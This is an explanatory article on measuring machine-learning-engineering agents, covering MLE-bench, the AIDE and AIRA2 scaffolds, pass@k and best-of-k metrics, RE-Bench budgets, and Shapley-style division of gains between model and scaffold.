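# How much of AI agents' progress in machine learning engineering comes from the model and how much from the search around it

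## The model, the scaffold and the score

Machine learning engineering is the work of getting a computer to make good predictions from data. It includes cleaning the data, choosing a method, training it, and finding out why the results are poor. AI agents can now do this work for hours without human help, and researchers measure them on benchmarks made from past competitions. Such an agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while the agent works. The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. One scaffold can run with different models. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run on Claude Opus or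 GPT-5. So when an agent's score rises, the cause may be a better model, a better scaffold, more computing, or some mixture, and the score alone does not show which.

The first results on MLE-bench, OpenAI's benchmark of machine learning competitions, show how large the scaffold's share can be. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o, with the same weights, under three scaffolds and counted how often it did well enough to win a medal. It did so in 0.8% of attempts under MLAB, a general-purpose research agent; 4.4% under OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent; and 8.7% under AIDE, which its developers wrote for this kind of competition.

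Invalid submissions explain little of the gap between scaffolds. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 44% of attempts under MLAB, 52% under OpenHands and 55% under AIDE. The share of attempts that beat the median human competitor varied much more, from 1.9% under MLAB to 7.1% under OpenHands and 14.4% under AIDE. Chan and colleagues point to how long each scaffold kept working. MLAB and OpenHands often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the time was up.

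Chan and colleagues then kept AIDE and changed the model. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview about doubled the score, while switching from MLAB to AIDE had multiplied GPT-4o's score by ten. The comparison is uneven because MLAB was a weak starting point and only GPT-4o ran under more than one scaffold. Still, anyone who saw only the MLAB result would have badly underrated GPT-4o.

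### What MLE-bench measures

Kaggle is a website that hosts prediction contests. An organiser posts a data set and a metric, and teams compete for the best score. Chan and colleagues chose 75 finished contests and sorted them by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. They rated 22 as low in complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret, so for most contests Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set and hid its answers from the agent.

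The agent receives the contest description and the data, and by default has 24 hours on a machine with one mid-range GPU. It must submit a file of predictions from a model it has trained. The rules forbid filling in answers from memory or looking up other people's solutions. A tool checks the file's format but gives no score.

The grader then places the submission on the contest's private leaderboard, the final ranking of the human teams, and applies Kaggle's medal rules. A submission earns at least a bronze if it places in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered, in the top 100 when 250 to 999 did, or in the top 10% when 1,000 or more did. In a large contest, gold goes to roughly the first ten places, plus one more for every 500 additional teams. The benchmark's main score is the **medal rate**, the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

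Many later papers also report the **percentile rank**, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, define as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place, with 1 the best. An agent that comes 101st among 1,001 entries has a percentile rank of 90 and just misses bronze. The medal rate counts that attempt as a failure, the same as last place. An improvement from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard contest does not show up in it at all.

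The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their own agent, AIRA2, with a rival, CobraAgent, after 24-hour runs. CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts and AIRA2 in 72.2%, but AIRA2 had the higher average percentile rank, 81.5 to CobraAgent's 72.7.

Scores also depend on which contests a study includes. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many studies use only the 22 low-complexity contests, known as MLE-bench Lite. Others use MLE-bench-30, OpenAI's selection of 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-complexity contests. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent's medal rate was 55.0% on Lite, 31.6% on the full benchmark and 25.8% on MLE-bench-30.

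A medal on MLE-bench means somewhat less for an agent than it did for a human contestant. Agents have newer tools than contestants had in, for example, 2015, and their language models may have been trained on the winners' write-ups. To test for the second problem, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on the rewritten versions and 8.5% on the originals, which suggests that familiarity with the contests did little to inflate its score, but doesn't settle the question for later models. Even so, *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes MLE-bench as the de facto test for agents of this kind.

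### One run of AIDE

Weco AI released AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) in April 2024. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the reference scaffold of MLE-bench and the base of most later agents. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as a search for the program with the highest validation score, which measures how well a program's predictions do on training data that the program has set aside for checking. The agent stores every program it has tried in a tree, in which each branch leads from a program to a revision of it.

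In one of the contests Jiang and colleagues used to test AIDE, entrants get two years of hourly bicycle rental counts, with roughly the last third of each month missing, and must predict the missing counts.

1. AIDE sends the language model the task description and a short preview of the data, such as the column names and the number of rows. The model replies with a brief plan and a complete Python program, which trains a predictor, computes a validation score and writes the submission file. This step is called drafting, and AIDE repeats it until it has a few different starting points.
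2. AIDE executes each program. A language model reads the printed output and records either the validation score or the fact that the program crashed. In the MLE-bench runs GPT-4o always did this reading, whichever model wrote the code.
3. A fixed rule picks the next step. If a program has crashed, and AIDE has not already spent too many repairs on it, the model gets the code and the error message and tries to debug it. Otherwise AIDE takes the working program with the best validation score and has the model improve it by exactly one change, so that the effect of that change is visible in the next score.
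4. The loop goes on until the time or the allowance of programs runs out. AIDE then submits the program with the best validation score, and the grader scores it on the hidden test data.

The prompts contain a summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the full history, so they stay short even in long runs. Studies set different limits on the number of attempts. Chan and colleagues let AIDE try up to 500 programs per contest, while the runs in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) stopped at 30.

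The language model writes all the code in this procedure, but it does not control when to stop or which program to work on next. This seems to account for much of the benefit to a model that would otherwise stop early. On MLE-bench Lite, Jiang and colleagues report a medal rate of 7.6% for o1-preview without AIDE and 36.4% with it.

The last step is the weak point, because the program with the best validation score is not always the best one. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but it fell at times because AIDE had replaced a better program with a worse one that had a higher validation score.

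### Five sources of a gain

Such an agent's score can improve with a change to the underlying model's weights, the operators, the search policy, the evaluation signal, or the amount of computing. An operator is a step that makes a new candidate program. AIDE's operators are drafting, debugging and improving. The search policy is the rule for choosing what to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it always builds on the best program so far. The evaluation signal is the score used to guide the search and choose the final program.

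In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed each of the five in turn. Their standard version uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs, and reaches a percentile rank of 71.8 on MLE-bench-30 after 24 hours.

| Source of the gain | What Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed | Percentile rank (standard version: 71.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.5 |
| Operators | One reply per step, in place of a small agent that can run code and fix errors before it hands in a program | 68.6 |
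| Search policy | Every attempt starts from scratch, in place of building on earlier programs | 64.0 |
| Evaluation signal | Scores that the agents report themselves, in place of a fixed test on data hidden from them | 56.8 |
| Computing | One GPU in place of eight | 56.8 |

The standard errors are between three and just over four points, so the difference for operators could be noise, but the other differences are larger. In this system, removing the reliable evaluation signal or seven of the eight GPUs lowered the score by more than the newer Gemini model raised it. The order could easily be different in another system, because the size of each effect depends on how good the other four parts already are.

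Toledo and colleagues argue that extra computing power helps an agent only if nothing else in the system holds it back. Chan and colleagues, for example, had earlier given GPT-4o a second GPU under the AIDE scaffold. Its medal rate hardly changed, and in the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. AIRA2 gains from more GPUs because its scaffold gives each one to a separate worker.

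Some gains are hard to attribute to a single cause. Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE in their own software environment and ran it with o1-preview, the same model that Chan and colleagues had used. The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 35.2% to 45.9%. Besides the new environment, their machines had a much larger GPU, and they limited each program to four hours instead of nine. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but it does show that two results for "AIDE with o1-preview" can differ by ten points without any improvement to the model or the search.

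### Reasoning inside the model and search outside it

An agent can try several ideas and keep the best one in two places. One is *internal reasoning*, where the model works through alternatives in its own output before it acts. Toledo and colleagues, for instance, prompted the model to think at length before answering. Their software then deleted the thoughts, so that later steps received only the answer. With these prompts, the model wrote about twice as much text per step as with AIDE's.

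In *external search*, the scaffold has the model produce several complete candidates, runs them and selects among them. In the "from scratch" version of AIRA2 in the table, for example, eight agents independently write and test programs for 24 hours, and the system submits the program that does best on validation data. The scaffold has run even the candidates it rejects, whereas the model drops ideas in its reasoning without testing them.

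Stronger individual steps and a longer search can partly substitute for each other. AIRA2's standard operators are agents that can reason, run commands and respond to the results within a single step. They led the one-reply operators by 5.5 points after three hours, 3.2 after 24 hours and 2.3 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the outer loop, which passes error messages and logs from one call to the next and so slowly makes up for the limits of a single call. The standard errors are wide, so the trend is suggestive at best, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a weaker step inside a longer search can score nearly as well as a stronger step.

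### Why the source of a gain matters

Forecasts of AI that improves AI depend on whether gains like these come from the model or from the search around it. Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench with such self-improvement in mind, and they warn that agents able to improve their own training code could advance AI faster than people can learn to make it safe. Better weights usually help on other tasks and under other scaffolds, although AIDE did better with o1-preview than with the newer o3 in Toledo and colleagues' tests. A scaffold tuned to Kaggle contests carries over less reliably. On RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of human experts after six hours, but the experts later caught up, and AIDE did poorly where the code base was large or an improvement took several steps. But a gain from search needs no new model,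 so it can arrive between releases and from people outside the company that trained the model. OpenAI reported a medal rate of 8% on MLE-bench-30 for GPT-5 with its own agent, while Toledo and colleagues got 25.8% with their agent and o3, an older OpenAI model. Differences in hardware and running time may explain part of that gap, but a forecaster who took 8% as the limit for models of that generation would have underestimated them by a factor of at least three.

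## What pass@1, pass@k and best-of-k measure

The 8% for GPT-5 and the 25.8% for the older o3 came from two different agents. A single agent can also get very different scores depending on how many attempts count and how the winner is chosen. **Pass@1** is the probability that one complete run succeeds. **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k complete runs succeeds when the true grader checks all of them. **Best-of-k** is the result of submitting whichever of k attempts an available selector ranks highest, for example by validation score.

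### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@8 is to run the agent eight times on every task and count the tasks with at least one success. But the result then depends a good deal on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made many more runs than k and used all of them. If n is the number of runs on a task and c the number that succeeded, their estimate for that task is

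pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the overall score is the average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of k runs in which nothing worked.

If an agent enters one contest five times and wins a medal twice, then n = 5 and c = 2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two of the five runs. Three runs failed, so C(3, 2) = 3 of the ten pairs contain only failures, and the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%.

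Chen and colleagues' formula is right on average, whatever the true success rate. They show that using the observed success rate of 40% to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64% instead is biased. This shortcut gives too low a figure on average because it works as if the same failed run could come up twice in a pair.

OpenAI estimated pass@k for Codex, its code-writing model, using 200 samples for each of 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. For a smaller version of the model, the best temperature (a setting for how random the output is) was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. A higher temperature helps at large k because it makes the answers more varied, and a hundred similar answers are hardly better than one. An agent tuned for single attempts can therefore score lower at large k than it would if it were tuned for many attempts.

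### Eight attempts at MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues (2024) ran o1-preview with AIDE 16 times on each MLE-bench contest, enough to estimate pass@k up to k = 8. The agent won a medal in 16.9% of contests at pass@1 and 34.1% at pass@8.

Eight attempts doubled o1-preview's score, but the gain would have been much larger if the model had the same chance of success on every contest. With a 16.9% chance on each, all eight attempts would fail about 23% of the time (0.831⁸), so pass@8 would be about 77%. GPT-4o's score likewise rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, well below the 42% that equal chances would have given.

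The shortfall means o1-preview's chance of success differs greatly from one contest to another. Suppose it had an even chance on about a third of the contests and no chance on the others. Then pass@1 would be about 17% and pass@8 about 34%, almost exactly what Chan and colleagues measured. The real chances surely vary more smoothly, but they must still be very uneven to produce these two numbers. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that agents did well on contests where a well-known approach works, but had trouble debugging and recovering from missteps.

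Three of the Python problems that Chen and colleagues describe show the same effect on a small scale. The first column below gives Codex's measured chance of solving each problem with a single sample, and the other columns are calculated from it.

| Chance in one attempt | Chance in 8 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 17% | 77% | almost 100% |
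| 0.5% | 4% | 39% |

Across the three problems, the average success rate rises from 36% with one attempt to 60% with eight. If each attempt had a 36% chance on every problem, the average would have risen to 97%. Most of the gain comes from the middle problem, because the easy one has little room to improve and the hard one is still rarely solved in eight attempts.

Repeated runs mainly help on tasks the model occasionally solves, where they make at least one success nearly certain. On tasks it almost never solves, a few more runs of the same agent add almost nothing, and progress requires a better model, a better scaffold or a very large number of attempts.

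### The selection gap

Pass@8 on MLE-bench uses the hidden answers to identify which of eight attempts won a medal. A user doesn't have those answers and must choose one attempt by other means. In their slides, Chan and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that tasks like these have automatic metrics, so in practice one can run many attempts and pick the best. That is true to the extent that the available metric agrees with the hidden one, and the validation scores that search agents use are noisy. Picking at random among o1-preview's eight attempts would give an expected medal rate of 16.9%, the same as pass@1. A selector better than chance would land between that and the pass@8 rate of 34.1%.

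Best-of-k can't exceed pass@k on the same runs with the same grader. If none of the k candidates is right, every selector fails, and if one of them is right, the selector may still choose another. The difference is the **selection gap**:

selection gap = pass@k − success rate of the selected attempts

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) defines the same quantity as the "generation-verification gap". For a graded score, such as a percentile rank, the equivalent is the best attempt's score minus the selected attempt's score.

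Most of the gain from extra samples can be lost when the true tests aren't available to choose among them. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Codex with further training, which solved 37.7% of the Python problems with one sample. With 100 samples and the true tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample whose words had the highest average probability according to the model, it solved 44.5%. This method achieved about 7 of the 40 percentage points gained with the true tests.

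Selectors have since become much better, at least on some tasks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, using five recorded agent runs for each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36. The pass@5 ceiling was therefore 86 of 89.

Their own selector is a group of language-model agents. One turns the task description into a list of requirements, without seeing what the original agent wrote about its work. Others devise checks for each requirement, run them on the files the original agent left, and review the results. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted", and the run with the best verdict wins. This selector got 80 tasks, a gap of six. A rival method with the same language model, which read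 the transcripts and scored them without running anything, got 74. More than three quarters of its scores on the 36 contested tasks were between 0.45 and 0.55, so many of its choices depended on tiny differences. The strongest published version of that method, with a different model, got about 78.

The figure of 80 is slightly too high because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if a passing run tied for first place. In two of the six misses, the selector verified a failing run because its checks relied on material that the agent itself had produced. In two others, it read a clause of the task too literally and rejected the only passing run. In the last two, it couldn't perform the decisive checks, for instance because they required an image model that its test environment couldn't run.

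Research code has been harder to check. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) deleted functions from the code of four published machine learning papers and had agents rewrite them and rerun the experiments. A run passed if its results came within 5% of those from the original code. With one function missing, GPT-4o went from 35.3% at pass@1 to 48.2% at pass@5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31.8% to 42.2%. When each model chose among its own five attempts, it did somewhat better than pass@1 but still fell well short of pass@5. This may be partly because the papers' numerical results had all been removed to prevent cheating, so the models had no known result to compare theirs with. The models were also older than the one Sun and colleagues used, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the checking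 procedure.

A good selector can improve results as much as a new model can. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many weak checkers, each too unreliable to use alone, to choose among repeated answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, without changing the model's weights. On a group of mathematics and reasoning tests, the selected answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, which had far more training in reasoning.

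Pass@k is a ceiling only on the score achievable by choosing among finished attempts. When Sun and colleagues let their checker report errors to an agent while it was still working, the agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the checker. That gain came from repairing work, so pass@k does not limit it.

The other limit is that the grader can accept wrong answers. One Terminal-Bench task is to write fast code that computes an eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix. A recorded run passed with code that gives wrong answers for some matrices. The official tests had checked correctness on only one matrix of each size, and Sun and colleagues' checker found a counterexample after trying about 4,000 matrices. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the grader, so more attempts also create more chances for a wrong answer to pass.

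### What counts as one attempt

One attempt was a single short function for Codex, but a whole search of up to 500 programs for AIDE on MLE-bench. In the 2024 runs, o1-preview took in about 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and generated about 200,000 for each contest it entered. Its pass@1 of 16.9% therefore already reflects a long search, from which AIDE chose the program with the best validation score. Pass@8 covers eight such searches, or up to 4,000 programs in total.

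"Pass@1" is ambiguous for any scaffold that searches. Suppose eight independent agents each write a program, and the program with the best validation score is kept. If a researcher starts the agents and counts them as eight attempts, the result is best-of-8. But the same computation with the same model counts as one run, and is reported as pass@1, when the scaffold starts the agents itself, as the "from scratch" version of AIRA2 does.

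Selection can also happen at each step within a run. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the agent for general tasks used a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model proposes six commands and rates each one twice, and Triframe runs the command with the highest average rating. Even an agent without this kind of scaffold makes several tries within a run if it can see error messages. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the agents' first version of the code crashed 69.4% of the time, and 29.1% of runs recovered to a working state after debugging.

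Pass@1 is still a reasonable measure, but it describes the whole agent, and two pass@1 scores are comparable only if both count roughly the same thing as one run. Chan and colleagues ask anyone who reports an MLE-bench score to give the model, the scaffold, the hardware and the running time. They don't ask for the tokens used, the money spent or the number of programs tested.

### Matching budgets

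A fair comparison gives both sides the same budget, but the winner may depend on whether the budget is measured in attempts, hours or money. On MLE-bench, o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4o when each had one attempt. With six attempts, GPT-4o scored 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one. Those six attempts could take up to 144 hours on a machine with a GPU, compared with 24 hours for o1-preview's one, so giving both models equal hours or GPU-hours also favours o1-preview. Giving both the same amount of money could favour either, depending on what the provider charges for each model's tokens.

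Models given the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. With the same scaffold and step limit, both models fixed 56.7% of the bugs at pass@1. But Nemotron's median successful run used several times as many tokens, so GPT-OSS would have been ahead under a tight token limit. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computing, since a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

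**GPU-hours** on MLE-bench measure use of the machine on which the agent trains its predictors. They exclude the computers that run the language model, which may cost more. An agent may also hardly use its GPU. GPT-4o under AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts with one GPU and 9.1% with none, so a reader would learn little about that agent from equal GPU-hours.

**Hours** depend on how fast the model's provider responds. METR ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 through an outside company under a time limit, and warned that the scores were sensitive to that company's speed. A faster server would have let the same model do more in the same time. Running time also grows with checking. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of 73 tasks with 63, the agent had one run per task in each case, but the runs with the checker took about ten times as long. They did not test the plain agent with that much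 extra time.

**Money** covers model tokens, rented hardware and checking in one figure, and is often what a user cares about. But prices change, so a comparison by cost goes out of date. The cost of selecting an answer is easy to overlook. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that a method which checks answers may need 10 to 128 times as much computing per question to do better than a majority vote. They cut the computing their checkers needed by 99.97% by training one small model to imitate them, and kept almost all the accuracy. Some studies set several limits together. Kim and colleagues stopped each run at 50 steps, 30 minutes or one dollar of model use. A cheap, slow model and an expensive, fast one will reach different limits.

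Results also depend on how the budget is divided between runs. GPT-4o under AIDE won medals in 11.8% of contests with a single 100-hour run and in 17.0% with six separate 24-hour runs. The comparison favours the separate runs, because they had 44 more hours in total and the best of them was selected using the true grader. But the long run earned a good part of its medals in the first few hours and added to them slowly after that, so starting a new run may help more than continuing the same search tree into a fifth day.

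Matching also avoids crediting a new scaffold with gains that a second attempt would have produced. Magnuson and colleagues compared an agent with a general command line to one that had to use a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program line by line. In single runs, each agent fixed bugs that the other missed, which suggested that using both would work better. But over three runs of each, most of the apparent specialisation disappeared. With Nemotron, one run of each agent fixed a combined 60.3% of the bugs, while two runs of the command-line agent fixed 62.7%. With GPT-OSS, the figures were 60.0% and 64.7%.

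### How RE-Bench compared agents with experts

METR's RE-Bench was an early attempt to give agents and human experts the same budget. Each task starts from working but poor machine learning code, which scores 0. A reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. Agents could run a command to see their current score, so choosing the best of several runs was far easier than on MLE-bench.

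METR gave the agents and the human experts a total time budget, and the agents' budget could be split into separate runs. Small trials suggested that DeepSeek-V3 did best in 30-minute runs, so METR gave it two runs for a one-hour budget and four for a two-hour budget, and counted the best result. The 61 human experts made 71 runs of eight hours each, aiming for a good score after two hours and the best possible score after eight. METR simulated longer human budgets by taking the best result from several experts, rather than having anyone work longer.

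| Total time | DeepSeek-V3 | Human experts | What METR reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best of 4 runs | Score at the two-hour mark | DeepSeek-V3's score rises with each larger budget |
| 8 hours | Best of 16 runs | Final score of one run | Experts average 0.64; DeepSeek-V3 matches an expert at the 24th percentile |
| 16 hours | Best of 32 runs | Best of two experts' runs | DeepSeek-V3 about equals o1 with one hour |
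| 32 hours | – | Best of four experts' runs | – |

Stronger models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did somewhat better. They ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of experts over eight hours, according to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh. Taking the best of several independent runs raised their ranking a good deal, but not to the level of the top experts.

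The design equates an expert's eight hours of continuous work with 16 short, independent runs by DeepSeek-V3. The result shows what a model can reach in eight hours of machine time, but gives little evidence that it could work on one problem continuously for that long. The human figures for 16 and 32 hours also combine separate attempts. Four experts who each start from scratch can't build on one another's work, and METR acknowledged that the figures might not reflect what one person would do with more time.

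Taking the best of many runs also rewards luck. METR left out one of the seven tasks because a model could score well on it by happening to pick good numbers, which gave agents an unfair advantage when only their best run counted. METR also gave o1 two-hour runs instead of 30-minute ones and used a different scaffold for Claude, so even the differences between models at a given number of hours are partly differences in search.

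By 2026 RE-Bench had become too easy to separate the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page counts as successes 1% of METR's logged runs for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V3 scores 0%, although its best-of-16 score had matched or beaten about a quarter of the experts. A pass mark for single runs can therefore hide much of what a model achieves over repeated attempts.

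METR's main public measure is now the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. METR makes about eight runs per task, on RE-Bench and two other sets of tasks, and fits a curve to the success rates (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The time horizon therefore measures what a typical run achieves, whereas the RE-Bench comparison measured the best of many runs. METR also has newer tests of research ability, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR has begun to look at real work inside a company too, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted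 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Which measure fits which question

Someone who gives an agent a job once and can't easily check the result needs to know how reliable it is, and pass@1 is the natural measure. A stricter measure is the probability that all k runs succeed, which Magnuson and colleagues write as pass^k. In three runs with the command line, Nemotron fixed 47.4% of the bugs every time, 18.0% once or twice and 34.6% never. Its pass@1 of 56.7% doesn't distinguish the bugs it fixes consistently from those it fixes only sometimes. An agent's measured ability can also depend heavily on the level of reliability required. In METR's early 2025 tests, DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of about half an hour at 50% reliability, but at 80% no model in the comparison had a horizon above 20 minutes.

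Pass@k measures what a system can achieve when a good checker is available to pick out successes. It suits tasks where failed attempts matter little and successes are easy to recognise, such as writing a mathematical proof that the software Lean can verify or finding an input that crashes a faulty program. Someone searching for a security flaw may need only one success in a hundred attempts. In most machine learning work, the checker is a validation score or another model, and best-of-k with that checker better predicts what a user will get. Pass@k is then useful mainly as a ceiling that shows how much a better selector could improve results without changing the model.

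Forecasters and safety evaluators usually want to know an agent's **reach under a stated budget**, meaning how far it could get with a certain amount of time, computing or money. One score is rarely enough to show this. A curve of scores at several budgets, like those METR drew for RE-Bench, shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. DeepSeek-V3's score was still rising at 16 hours, and METR expected meaningfully higher scores from agents with more total time, so that result is better read as a lower bound than as a limit.

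## How a gain can be divided between model and scaffold

A curve of scores at several budgets shows how well one agent can do, but not how much of a newer agent's lead comes from its model and how much from its scaffold. Dividing the gain between them requires at least four scores, one for each pairing of the old or new model with the old or new scaffold.

### The two-by-two comparison

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
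|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

The whole gain is D − A. The new model adds C − A under the old scaffold and D − B under the new one. The new scaffold likewise adds B − A with the old model and D − C with the new one. The **main effect** of a change is the average of its two values, so for the model it is

½ × [(C − A) + (D − B)]

The **interaction** is the difference between the same two values:

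interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

The interaction is the same when calculated from the scaffold's side. It is positive if the two changes together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, and negative if each change adds less once the other has been made.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this grid the minimal valid design in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. All four cells must use the same task order, machine environment, grading script, model interface settings and stopping rules. The two scaffolds must differ in something likely to affect long tasks, such as how they shorten the history, what error messages they pass on, or whether they check the work. Zhang and colleagues accept one simpler protocol, which runs every model under a single fixed scaffold. It ranks the models cleanly, but only for that scaffold, and does not measure what the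 scaffold contributed.

The first medal rates on MLE-bench cover only three of the four combinations of model and scaffold: GPT-4o scored 0.8% under MLAB and 8.7% under AIDE, and o1-preview scored 16.9% under AIDE. If the scaffold is changed first, it accounts for 7.9 points of the gain and the model for 8.2, about half each. Chan and colleagues did not run o1-preview under MLAB. If it had doubled GPT-4o's score there, as it roughly did under AIDE, it would have reached 1.6%. Changing the model first would then add 0.8 points, and changing the scaffold would add the other 15.3. In this example, the order changes how the 16.1-point gain is divided, but not the gain itself or the measured scores.

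### Averaging over the order

If the two changes interact, the credit for each depends on which comes first. A common way to remove this dependence is the **Shapley value** from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Two changes have only two orders, so each change's Shapley share equals its main effect, and the method splits the interaction equally between them.

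Researchers who study AI progress have used this convention before. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied it to divide improvements in image classification between better algorithms, more computing and more data. The statistical model was nonlinear, so its coefficients couldn't serve as shares. Shapley shares add up to the whole gain and give equal contributors equal credit, and no other method has all of the Shapley method's desirable properties. But the share credited to algorithms ranged from about 25% to 71%, depending on which two image classifiers were compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the same convention to divide progress between algorithms and computing.

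The Shapley value hides the interaction, which is often what a reader most needs to know. In these three invented cases the shares are identical:

| Case | Neither change | New model only | New scaffold only | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gains add up | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 and 10 |
| Both changes are necessary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 and 10 |
| Either change is enough | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 and 10 |

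Someone who asks how much an outsider could gain by using the new scaffold with the old model would get three different answers: 10 points, nothing, or the full 20.

The shares can also depend on how a researcher groups the changes. Suppose a new model, a new tool and a new checker together add 30 points, but any two of them add nothing without the third. Split equally, the gain gives each change 10 points. If the researcher counts the tool and the checker as one change, "the scaffold", the model's share of the same gain rises to 15 points.

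### A worked example from AIRA2

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the percentile ranks of their agent AIRA2 on MLE-bench-30:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank, t the running time in hours, and N the number of parallel workers, each with its own GPU. With no workers or no time, g and P are both zero. As either N or t grows, P approaches 100 more and more slowly. The constant α controls how fast P approaches 100, γ sets the effect of time, and β sets the effect of extra workers.

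| Model | α | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.973 | 2.631 | 4.854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.673 | 0.481 | 4.854 (carried over) |

The formula reproduces the reported scores only with base-10 logarithms. For Gemini 3.0 with one worker and 24 hours, γt + 1 is 64.1 and its logarithm is 1.807, while βN + 1 is 5.85 and its logarithm is 0.767. This gives g = 0.973 × 1.807 × 0.767 = 1.35 and P = 57.4, close to the measured score of 56.8. Natural logarithms would give about 88.

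The same calculation fills the whole grid for 24-hour runs. The differences come from unrounded values.

| | One worker | Eight workers | Gain from extra workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 | 57.4 (measured: 56.8) | 73.8 (measured: 71.8) | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 69.3 | 82.5 (measured: 81.5) | 13.2 |
| Gain from the newer model | 11.8 | 8.7 | |

Both changes together add 25.0 points. If the extra workers are counted first, they account for 16.3 points and the model for 8.7. If the model is counted first, it accounts for 11.8 points and the workers for 13.2. The model's share is therefore 35% or 47%, depending on the order. The Shapley shares, which average the two orders, are 10.2 points (41%) for the model and 14.8 (59%) for the workers. The extra workers account for more of the gain in either order.

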